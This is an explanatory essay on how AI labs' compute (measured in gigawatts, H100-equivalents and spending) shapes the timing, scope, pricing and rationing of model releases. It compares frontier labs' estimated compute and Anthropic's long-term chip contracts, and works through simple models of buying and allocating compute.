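# How a lead in computing power shapes when and how widely AI labs release their models

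## What is a compute lead, and which release decisions can it affect?

In the AI industry, "compute" means the AI chips a company can run, measured by how much calculation they do. A frontier lab is a company or division that trains models at or near the best available level. Frontier labs include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A lab has a compute lead over a rival when it has more usable compute at a given time.

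A compute lead affects releases because a lab needs chips both to develop a model and to run it for users. When chips are scarce, the lab has to divide them between serving a big launch and developing its next model. How much a lead matters depends on what counts as "usable" compute and which part of a release it might affect.

### What the chips do

AI chips are processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists three uses for them: research, training, and running finished models.

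A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the chips run text through the model in batches and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training begins with pre-training on general text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely.

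Before a lab commits to a final training run, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates synthetic data (model-written text used to train other models) and trains models that it never releases. This exploration takes most of the development budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. These figures are shares of dollars spent, have wide error bars and cover only three companies. Still, they suggest that a lab short of chips for a launch can postpone many experiments before it has to interrupt the training run for its next flagship model.

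Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The model's parameters no longer change, but each answer takes some computation, so the total compute needed grows with use. A training run takes the same amount of compute however many people later use the model. Inference for customers is called "serving". A lab also runs its models for its own staff, to write code or analyse experiments, and it can do this internal deployment even if it never releases the model.

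A lab can usually shift chips between these uses because the arithmetic is much the same in all of them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware quotes the passage in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has also built software that spreads work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

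A lab can't always move chips between serving and research. A large pre-training run needs thousands of tightly connected chips, while serving can use scattered groups. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to labs' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that the lab may be unable to move those chips to research. Where a lab can move a chip, using it has an opportunity cost, which is what the chip would have earned or produced in its best other use.

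### Gigawatts, H100-equivalents and dollars

Labs seldom publish chip counts, so outsiders use other measures. Companies often announce electrical power, in gigawatts (GW). This figure can cover the computing equipment alone ("IT power") or the whole facility, including cooling, and it doesn't account for how good the chips are.

The H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, corrects for that. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. 8-bit arithmetic is coarse but precise enough for much AI work. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is worth about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

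The third measure is money, usually a year's spending on rented computing.

OpenAI put its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW. To turn that into H100e, one needs the mix of chips:

H100e = (IT power ÷ power per installed chip) × H100e per chip

Epoch AI estimates that an installed H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,453 watts. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, draws about 2,090 watts and has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 GW could run 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. OpenAI's actual mix is not public, so Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added chips each year in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. This gave an estimate of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

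An estimate based on spending is almost the same. Epoch AI used reported annual totals ($16.3 billion for 2025) to estimate OpenAI's annual rate of spending at the end of 2025. It divided that rate by the hourly price of an H100e and the number of hours in a year, and got 1.64 million H100e. The agreement is reassuring but may be partly luck, since the estimates for the end of 2024 are 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

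The size of a compute lead can vary a good deal with the measure used. In 2025, OpenAI led Anthropic by about 36% in gigawatts, if the 1.4 GW that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors is accurate. The lead was about 46% in H100 equivalents (H100e), based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and about 140% in reported spending over the year. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the larger gap in spending, including that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and that it uses many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google.

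### Why "more compute" is ambiguous

Even with one unit, two people can disagree about who is ahead because they are counting different chips.

To launch a model, a lab needs the right to run chips, so ownership is a poor guide to its computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company, so those figures show little compute for either lab. The right to run rented chips can lapse. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceXAI, the lab inside Elon Musk's SpaceX (formerly xAI), agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic now plans data centres of its own, according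 to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

A lab's operational compute is the chips it has running now, while its contracted compute is what it has ordered or reserved for later years. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Tom's Hardware puts its named contracts, which stretch to 2036, at roughly $800 billion. Some of that compute may never arrive. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter's reading of the revised filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counts $213.8 billion that depends on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that a party can terminate. Contract totals reflect what a lab hopes to have in 2029 and are almost no help in judging whether it can serve a model next month. Even delivered chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by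 the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two quarters.

A lab inside a larger company may get only part of that company's computing power. Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. But roughly half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and advertising and recommendation systems use another part. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. There is good evidence that Google has the most compute, but not that Google DeepMind does.

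Last, what a lab can do with its chips depends on its methods as well as its physical compute. A compute multiplier is a technical improvement that gives the same result with less compute, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the lab's compute multipliers. A lab with 1 million H100e has as much effective compute as a rival with 2 million if its methods are twice as efficient. OpenAI's chief financial officer writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), "Better software makes hardware more productive." She has an interest in saying so, but nobody seriously disputes it. Compute multipliers are hard to measure from outside a lab, though. For instance, Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% against Opus 5, through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". That figure combines the two effects, so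 nobody can calculate the multiplier from it.

The compute that matters for a launch is operational, under the lab's control, and either idle or worth diverting from other work. A lab can have the most compute in the industry and still have very little that meets these conditions.

### The decisions inside a release

Rolling out a model involves separate decisions, and compute affects some of them far more than others.

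1. Whether to release at all. Compute can hardly ever forbid this, because a lab can serve even a very expensive model to a few dozen customers at a high enough price. It can make a release unattractive, if the same chips would earn or produce more elsewhere. A flat refusal has to come from somewhere else: the model is too dangerous, the law stands in the way, or the product does not work well enough.

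2. To whom first. In a staged release, a lab gives a model to a few users and later to more. Compute can limit how many people are in the first group. It cannot settle which people. Anthropic runs trusted access programs meant to block misuse, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes, and there the selection is about safety. A lab that was only short of chips would presumably pick the customers who pay most. Unhelpfully for outside observers, the two lists may contain many of the same large companies.

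3. On which products and subscription tiers. The same model can appear in a chat app, in a coding tool, or through an API, the interface by which other companies' software sends it requests. It can be open to free users or only to those on the dearer plans. Compute can limit all of this, since free users bring in no subscription revenue and a coding tool that works for an hour uses far more calculation than a short chat. Safety matters too where one product gives the model more power to act. So does plain readiness, because a chat app may be finished months before the coding tool is.

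4. At what price. The cost of serving sets a floor for any lab that does not want to lose money on each request, and in a shortage a higher price thins out demand. Safety has little to do with it. Competition has a great deal: Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September 2026 after OpenAI had made a fivefold reduction in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A price cut is therefore weak evidence that a lab has chips to spare.

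5. With what usage caps. Caps are a form of rationing, which means limiting the use of a model by caps, queues, price or exclusion because demand exceeds capacity. Of all the decisions, this one depends most directly on compute. A lab may also cap use to slow down abusers, but it would hardly tighten a limit every weekday afternoon for that reason.

6. In full size or as a smaller, distilled version. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs very roughly a tenth of the calculation per word, so the same chips serve many more people, at some loss of quality. Compute can push a lab towards this. Safety can as well, if the full model has abilities that the lab would rather keep back.

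7. When. Compute comes in at two points, in how long the model takes to train and in how soon there are chips to serve it. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI stopped short of training GPT-5 at a larger scale because doing so would have taken more time and compute while the market was pressing. Safety can set the date too. Anthropic held up the pre-training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Lateness is expensive: models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, Yeni Şafak reports.

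A lab's safety reasons for a release decision can't always be separated from its compute reasons, because safety work also needs chips. Safety research competes with model development for compute and other resources, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A lab that says it needs another month of testing may be waiting for results, or for the compute to run the tests.

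### An invented case

Suppose a lab has 1 million H100e and uses 400,000 to serve customers and 600,000 for research and training. It has just finished a model that needs three times as much computation per request as the old one. Safety testing and legal review found no problems. Moving every customer to the new model would take 1.2 million H100e, more than the lab has. Another 500,000 are under contract and will arrive in eight months.

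If a quarter of all requests go to the new model, it needs 300,000 H100e, and the old model needs another 300,000 for the rest. The lab can meet that need by moving 200,000 H100e from research. The number of chips limits how many requests the new model can handle, but the lab can choose who sends them. It could serve only its business customers, or let everyone send a quarter of their requests to the new model. The lab could also spend six weeks distilling a version that needs no more compute to run than the old model, and offer that to everyone. After that, it wouldn't need to take chips from research.

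A rival with 2 million H100e and the same number of customers could serve the full model to everyone and still have 800,000 H100e left for research. If that rival also had twice as many customers, each making the same number of requests, it would have to ration too.

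## Who has the most compute, and how did they come to have it?

OpenAI probably had more compute than any other frontier lab at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind was so close that it may really have been ahead. Anthropic came third and has gained on OpenAI since then. The best public estimates are the ones Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
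|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is the AI division of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

To get the intervals, Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values, drew many combinations from those ranges, and kept the central 90% of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the ranges are guesswork. The intervals therefore reflect how confident its researchers are in their estimates, and that confidence could be wrong.

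### Where the estimates come from

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, so its growth is the easiest to trace. Its power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, from about 103,000 H100e to 1.74 million over the same two years, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

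Anthropic publishes no such figure, so Epoch AI started from a guess by a rival, OpenAI, whose April 2026 investor memo put it at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI treated the guess as uncertain and used a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It then assumed that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. The blended rate is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

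Epoch AI checked OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic against what outsiders can see, because OpenAI had an obvious motive to make a competitor look small to investors. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably also serves Anthropic. Anthropic rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere too, so a total above 1 million H100e is easy to believe. Amazon has also said it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW ran on Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips, which is plausible for Amazon's biggest outside customer.

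Spending matches OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's compute less closely. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 bill at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic has since given its own figure of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which is 45% of OpenAI's spending. Spending alone would suggest a lower estimate than OpenAI's, so there is little sign that OpenAI skewed its estimate downwards.

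Epoch AI had to estimate Google DeepMind's computing power from Google's total. Of Google's 4.98 million H100e, roughly 69%, or 3.42 million, was probably running. Half of that goes to Google's cloud business, and Epoch AI attributed 35% of this half to DeepMind because businesses access the Gemini models through it. Epoch AI also attributed 57% of the other half to DeepMind, for a total of 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

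The order of the top two labs depends on those percentages, which nobody outside Google knows. If DeepMind's overall share had been 51% instead of 46%, it would have had as much compute as OpenAI. It may have been that high. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training and research used about 40% of Google's compute, not counting any chips that serve Gemini to users. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of AI research. OpenAI's whole research and development budget was only slightly more, at $19 billion, and Google pays much less per chip because it uses its own and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. But Google's advertising, search, maps and translation also need AI chips, which leaves less compute for DeepMind.

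Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI has a similar problem, because it leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might raise the figure by as much as 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e. Leaving them out seems right when considering release decisions, since OpenAI can't move those chips to other work.

The Meta estimate uses the same method as Google's. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which three-quarters was running, and about half of the running chips went to the AI lab rather than to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI calls its range for that last share "vibe-sy", which is fair, since part of the evidence is offhand remarks on a podcast. SpaceXAI's figure is much firmer. SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it has at Colossus 1 and 2, its data centres near Memphis, and these came to about 554,000 H100e. Other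 sites and rented chips add perhaps 60,000. (Epoch AI's technical documentation has a slightly higher total, 635,000.)

### What has changed since December 2025

Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, so the evidence since December comes from spending and announcements. Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in spending. According to a November 18, 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

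OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months, and would reach about $30 billion for the year if its fourth-quarter spending were slightly above its third. On those figures, OpenAI's spending is about 1.7 times Anthropic's, down from 2.2 times in 2025. If each company's spending kept growing at its current rate, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in annual spending in 2028. But Epoch AI argued in May that the two labs would reach the limits of world chip production within a few years, so those rates may well not continue.

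Forecasts of capacity differ more. In its April memo, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW a year later. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited the next month put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If those are right, OpenAI's lead in capacity will be nearly gone by then. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

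By mid-2026, SpaceX had computing power equivalent to about 1.4 million H100 GPUs at its two Colossus sites, more than twice what it had in December 2025. It has since rented much of that capacity to other labs.

Leads of this size also matter less as production grows. Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google's AI processors (TPUs), shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier, in December 2025. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic that month was about 550,000 H100e, which is less than one month of Broadcom's TPU shipments at the third-quarter rate.

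### Buying before demand is known

A lab has to order most of its compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has said that "really small movements in monthly or weekly growth rates" lead to very different outcomes. For example, a company that grows by 10% a month is 5.6 times as big after 18 months, while one that grows by 15% a month is 12.4 times as big. A lab that planned for the lower rate and got the higher one would have less than half the compute it needed.

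Suppose a lab must order compute a year ahead at a price of 1 per unit, and each unit earns 2 if customers turn out to need it and nothing if they don't. If p is the probability that customers will need the next unit, that unit brings in 2p on average, so the lab should buy it as long as 2p is more than 1. As the lab buys more, p falls, and it should stop when p reaches 1/2. It then has enough compute to cover demand with probability 1/2.

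Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 million and 4 million units. The lab should buy 2.5 million. Half the time it will run short and have to turn customers away, even though it made the best decision it could.

Labs can do something with spare chips, though. If the lab can resell an unneeded unit, or use it for research worth 0.5, the next unit brings in 2p + 0.5(1 − p) on average. This is more than 1 whenever p is above 1/3. So the lab should now buy enough to cover demand with probability 2/3, which is 3 million units. In general:

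best probability of covering demand = (r − c) ÷ (r − s)

Here r is what a needed unit earns, c is what it costs, and s is what an unneeded unit is worth.

The best purchase depends a lot on s. Chips it can't use might ruin a lab that borrowed heavily. If each unneeded unit does a further 0.5 of damage on top of its price, s is −0.5, the probability drops to 0.4, and the lab should buy only 2.2 million units. Being able to rent more at the last minute also lowers the best early purchase. If a lab that runs short can rent extra units at 1.5 each, ordering a unit early saves it only 1.5, so 1.5 replaces the 2 in the formula. With s back at 0.5, the best purchase falls from 3 million to 2.5 million.

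Two labs with the same forecast of demand can still buy very different amounts of compute. The lab with more money, or with more valuable research to run on idle chips, should buy more.

### Amodei's caution and OpenAI's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for buying less compute. At the New York Times DealBook conference in December 2025, he said that some players were "YOLO-ing" and that they "pull the risk dial too far", which most people took to mean OpenAI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". He had the impression that some of the others had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks. The newsletter writer taekim quotes both remarks in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Amodei thinks an unneeded unit of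 compute has low or negative value, because a lab that can't pay for its contracts may go under.

OpenAI replied in its April memo to investors, where it also claimed that compute decides the competition. It said that it would not pass on to customers "the costs of short-sightedness on compute", and that its growth in capacity was "materially ahead and widening". taekim agreed that Anthropic had underestimated demand, and pointed out that Claude often went down under the load. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April.

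A few days before the memo, however, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for its shares. It also credited Anthropic with discipline.

OpenAI was right that demand would exceed the compute Anthropic had bought. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute later in 2026, and that Anthropic says this costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts.

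But I doubt that is the main reason for the gap at the end of 2025, and the dates count against it.

Anthropic would have ordered most of that capacity in the second half of 2024, when it was a small business. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Korea Times, so it earned less than $400 million in 2024. It spent about six times that on compute in the same year, which few people would call cautious. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024 (about 384,000 H100e against 209,000) and 1.5 times as much a year later. OpenAI started with far more users and raised more money, which probably explains more of the gap than Amodei's caution does.

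One year of very high demand does not settle whether the caution was wise. If demand had stalled in early 2026, the lab with fewer contracts would have looked prudent. Buying less also helped Anthropic, because it used its scarce chips for work that brought in revenue. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, after the expensive short-term purchases.

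### Catching up by renting

A lab that has bought too little can rent more, and 2026 gave a good test of how fast that works.

Anthropic's large deals with its usual suppliers could do little to ease its chip shortage in spring 2026, because the capacity would take months or years to come online. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which would bring more than a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In April 2026 it signed for up to 5 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, and for about 3.5 GW of TPUs that Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031, as InterCapital describes. Amazon aimed to have only about 1 GW of the new Trainium capacity running in 2026.

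Anthropic's May 2026 deal with SpaceX covers all of Colossus 1, which was already running, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, with the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. That is half of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic five months earlier. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Over a full year that is $15 billion, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

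Computing power costs more when a buyer needs it quickly. Google also rents from SpaceX, and its deal is easier to price because it covers a definite number of chips. From October 2026, Google will pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably worth about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e per hour. In August 2025, long contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60, according to survey figures that Epoch AI cites. Market prices rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which explains only a small part of the difference.

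Renting from a competitor is also risky. SpaceX could take back its chips for its own models, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace about 280,000 H100e or cut back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with compute, and they invest in it, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. It's hard to say how likely that is, though all three earn a great deal from Anthropic and most of their contracts run for years.

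### The size and terms of the long contracts

Since Amodei's comments about risk, Anthropic has made very large commitments of its own. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of computing contracts that it could not cancel. By early 2026 its long-term commitments had passed $417 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In September Reuters saw a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was either impossible to cancel or owed whether or not Anthropic used the chips, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports.

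Anthropic blacked out the total in its public S-1 of October 26, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. It disclosed the figure, $895.4 billion, in an amendment on November 2. These totals count different things, so the increase from one to the next is not an exact measure of new deals.

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) has the fullest account of the amendment. The largest contracts, with terms from Infobae and CNA, are:

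| Supplier | Amount and period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google; Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon; Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
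| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

Two smaller infrastructure companies, Nscale and Lambda, together account for another $86 billion. The $895.4 billion total excludes $125 to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion of chips from AMD. It includes $213.8 billion of deals that are conditional or can be terminated. Without those deals, the total is about $680 billion.

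About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year at the same rate. If revenue stopped growing now, the next year's commitments would take all of it. Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* forecasts that the share sale will add more than $100 billion. Together, these would carry the company through a year or two of weak revenue, but not a decade. Contracts like these also give a lab a reason to release new models to paying customers quickly.

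Suppliers and banks carry some of the risk. In a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, four financial firms will fund a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom will cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips, since fewer companies can use them. In the buying example, this lowers the value of an unneeded unit, which is a reason to order fewer.

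OpenAI's commitments are harder to set out because its filing for a share sale is confidential and its contract terms are not public. In the April memo, it said it had identified more than 8 GW of capacity and was planning for 30 GW by 2030. A source told taekim that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from, which leaves about 8 GW of the target unaccounted for. OpenAI is also part of Stargate, a $500 billion building plan whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

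A typical 1 GW data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. At today's costs, going from 1.9 GW to 30 GW would take more than $1 trillion. Cloud companies would pay most of that up front and recover it from OpenAI in rent, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $895.4 billion. Still, OpenAI's plans seem at least as large. They are also less firm, as far as outsiders can tell, because a target for 2030 is much easier to drop than a lease.

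## How does a lab divide its compute between customers and its own research?

A lab with long contracts pays for most of its chips whether or not it uses them, so it keeps them busy, but it still has to choose what to run on them. In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in April 2026, Ben Thompson argues that the cost that matters when a lab serves a customer is the opportunity cost, meaning the other work the same chips could have done.

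Thompson was replying to Doug O'Laughlin, an analyst who wrote in January 2025 that AI had brought marginal costs back to the technology industry. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. In Thompson's example, a factory costs $1,000 to build and each widget costs another $10 to make. The owner will sell widgets at any price above $10, even at an overall loss, because the $1,000 is already spent. One more visitor to a website costs almost nothing, so Google and Facebook could afford to serve everyone. O'Laughlin thought reasoning models, which calculate for longer to give better answers, had ended this near-zero cost of serving one more user.

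Thompson agrees that AI companies can't serve everyone, but he gives a different reason. Electricity costs little compared with the chips, so a company runs its chips all the time, and one more request hardly changes its bills. But each request takes up chip time that the company can't use for anything else.

If marginal cost were the obstacle to serving customers, a lab would serve anyone who paid more than the price of the electricity. But if the obstacle is opportunity cost, the lab will turn away even customers who would pay for both the electricity and the chip whenever it has something more valuable to run.

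Thompson's account fits chips on long contracts better than chips rented at short notice. If a lab rents more chips to serve more customer requests, the rent is an ordinary marginal cost. Thompson suspected in April that Anthropic would get more compute from cloud companies and pay "dearly" for it, which would lower its margins somewhat. Its adjusted operating margin then fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, largely because of the short-term compute, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

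### Microsoft put its own products first

Thompson's main example is Microsoft, which rents computing power to other companies through its cloud business, Azure. Azure had grown more slowly than Wall Street expected, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, explained why on a call with investors.

Microsoft had given its new chips first to its own AI assistants, M365 Copilot for office work and GitHub Copilot for programming. Research and product development came next, including the work of AI specialists it had recently hired. Azure's customers got "the remainder". Hood added that if all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, its growth would have been over 40 percent. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said later in the call that Microsoft's own products have higher gross margins and that their customers are worth more over time.

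Hood had a motive to blame a chip shortage, since a missed forecast looks much worse for a company when the cause is weak demand. But executives can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors, and the order of priority she described didn't make Azure look good. It's reasonable to believe her about the order, but to be more careful with the claim that customers would have paid to use every extra chip.

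Microsoft has to balance the needs of its Azure customers, including OpenAI, against those of its own software. Anthropic's warning that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first has a factual basis, because one of them has told investors that it does so.

### The allocation rule

The argument leads to a simple rule. A lab should serve a group of users with a model when a unit of compute earns at least as much there as in its best other use. For customers, the earnings are:

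earnings per unit of compute = price per token ÷ compute per token

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and many customers pay by the token.

Suppose an old model earns 2 per unit of compute. A new model is better but needs five times as much compute per token. If customers will pay five times as much per token, the new model also earns 2, and the lab loses nothing by offering it. But if the lab puts it in a flat-rate subscription, where users pay the same as before and use just as many tokens, the lab earns the same revenue from five times the compute, or 0.4 per unit.

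Whether 0.4 is good enough depends on what else the lab could do with its chips. Say these are its options, with the best at the top:

| Use | Units it can absorb | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research | 20 | 4 |
| Good research | 20 | 3 |
| Existing customers: old model, or new model at five times the price | 50 | 2 |
| Less promising research | 20 | 1.5 |
| New model for people who would subscribe at the flat rate only to get it | 60 | 0.4 |
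| Long-shot research | No limit | 0.3 |

A lab with 100 units of compute allocates them in the table's order, starting at the top: 40 to the better research, 50 to existing customers and the last 10 to less promising research. The flat-rate newcomers get nothing, because serving them would mean giving up research worth 1.5 per unit.

If the lab gets 30 more units, it uses ten to finish the less promising research. The other 20 go to the newcomers, who bring in 0.4, compared with 0.3 for a long shot. That is enough to serve a third of them, and with 170 units in total the lab could serve them all. The model, its price and its dangers haven't changed, so the lab has moved from a narrow release to a wide one only because it has more chips.

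A lab gains less from giving a new model to existing subscribers than to new ones. Suppose a subscriber pays 2 a month and uses 1 unit of compute on the old model or 5 on the new one. If she would have stayed anyway, giving her the new model uses 4 more units and brings in no extra revenue. If there is a 50% chance that she would otherwise leave for a rival, the new model saves 1 of revenue on average and uses 4.5 more units, a return of about 0.22 per extra unit. The main reason to give subscribers a compute-heavy model is therefore the fear of losing them. A lab can also improve the return considerably by limiting how much each subscriber uses.

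Anthropic's prices are close to those in the example. *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the research firm Sacra, lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model, costs a fifth as much, at $2 and $10. At those prices, a Claude Pro subscriber's monthly $20 would buy 2 million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5 but only 400,000 from Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute each model needs per token, so outsiders can't tell whether it earns as much per chip from Fable as from Sonnet.

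The rule also helps explain why Anthropic cut prices while it was short of compute, when a lab with too many customers would normally raise them. Nolan reports that price cuts with new models, together with contract discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. But if a new model needs 25% less compute per task, the lab can charge 25% less and still earn the same per chip. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that it made its September cuts "while preserving our margins". If that's true, efficiency gains offset the cuts, though pressure from OpenAI's prices probably contributed to the decision too.

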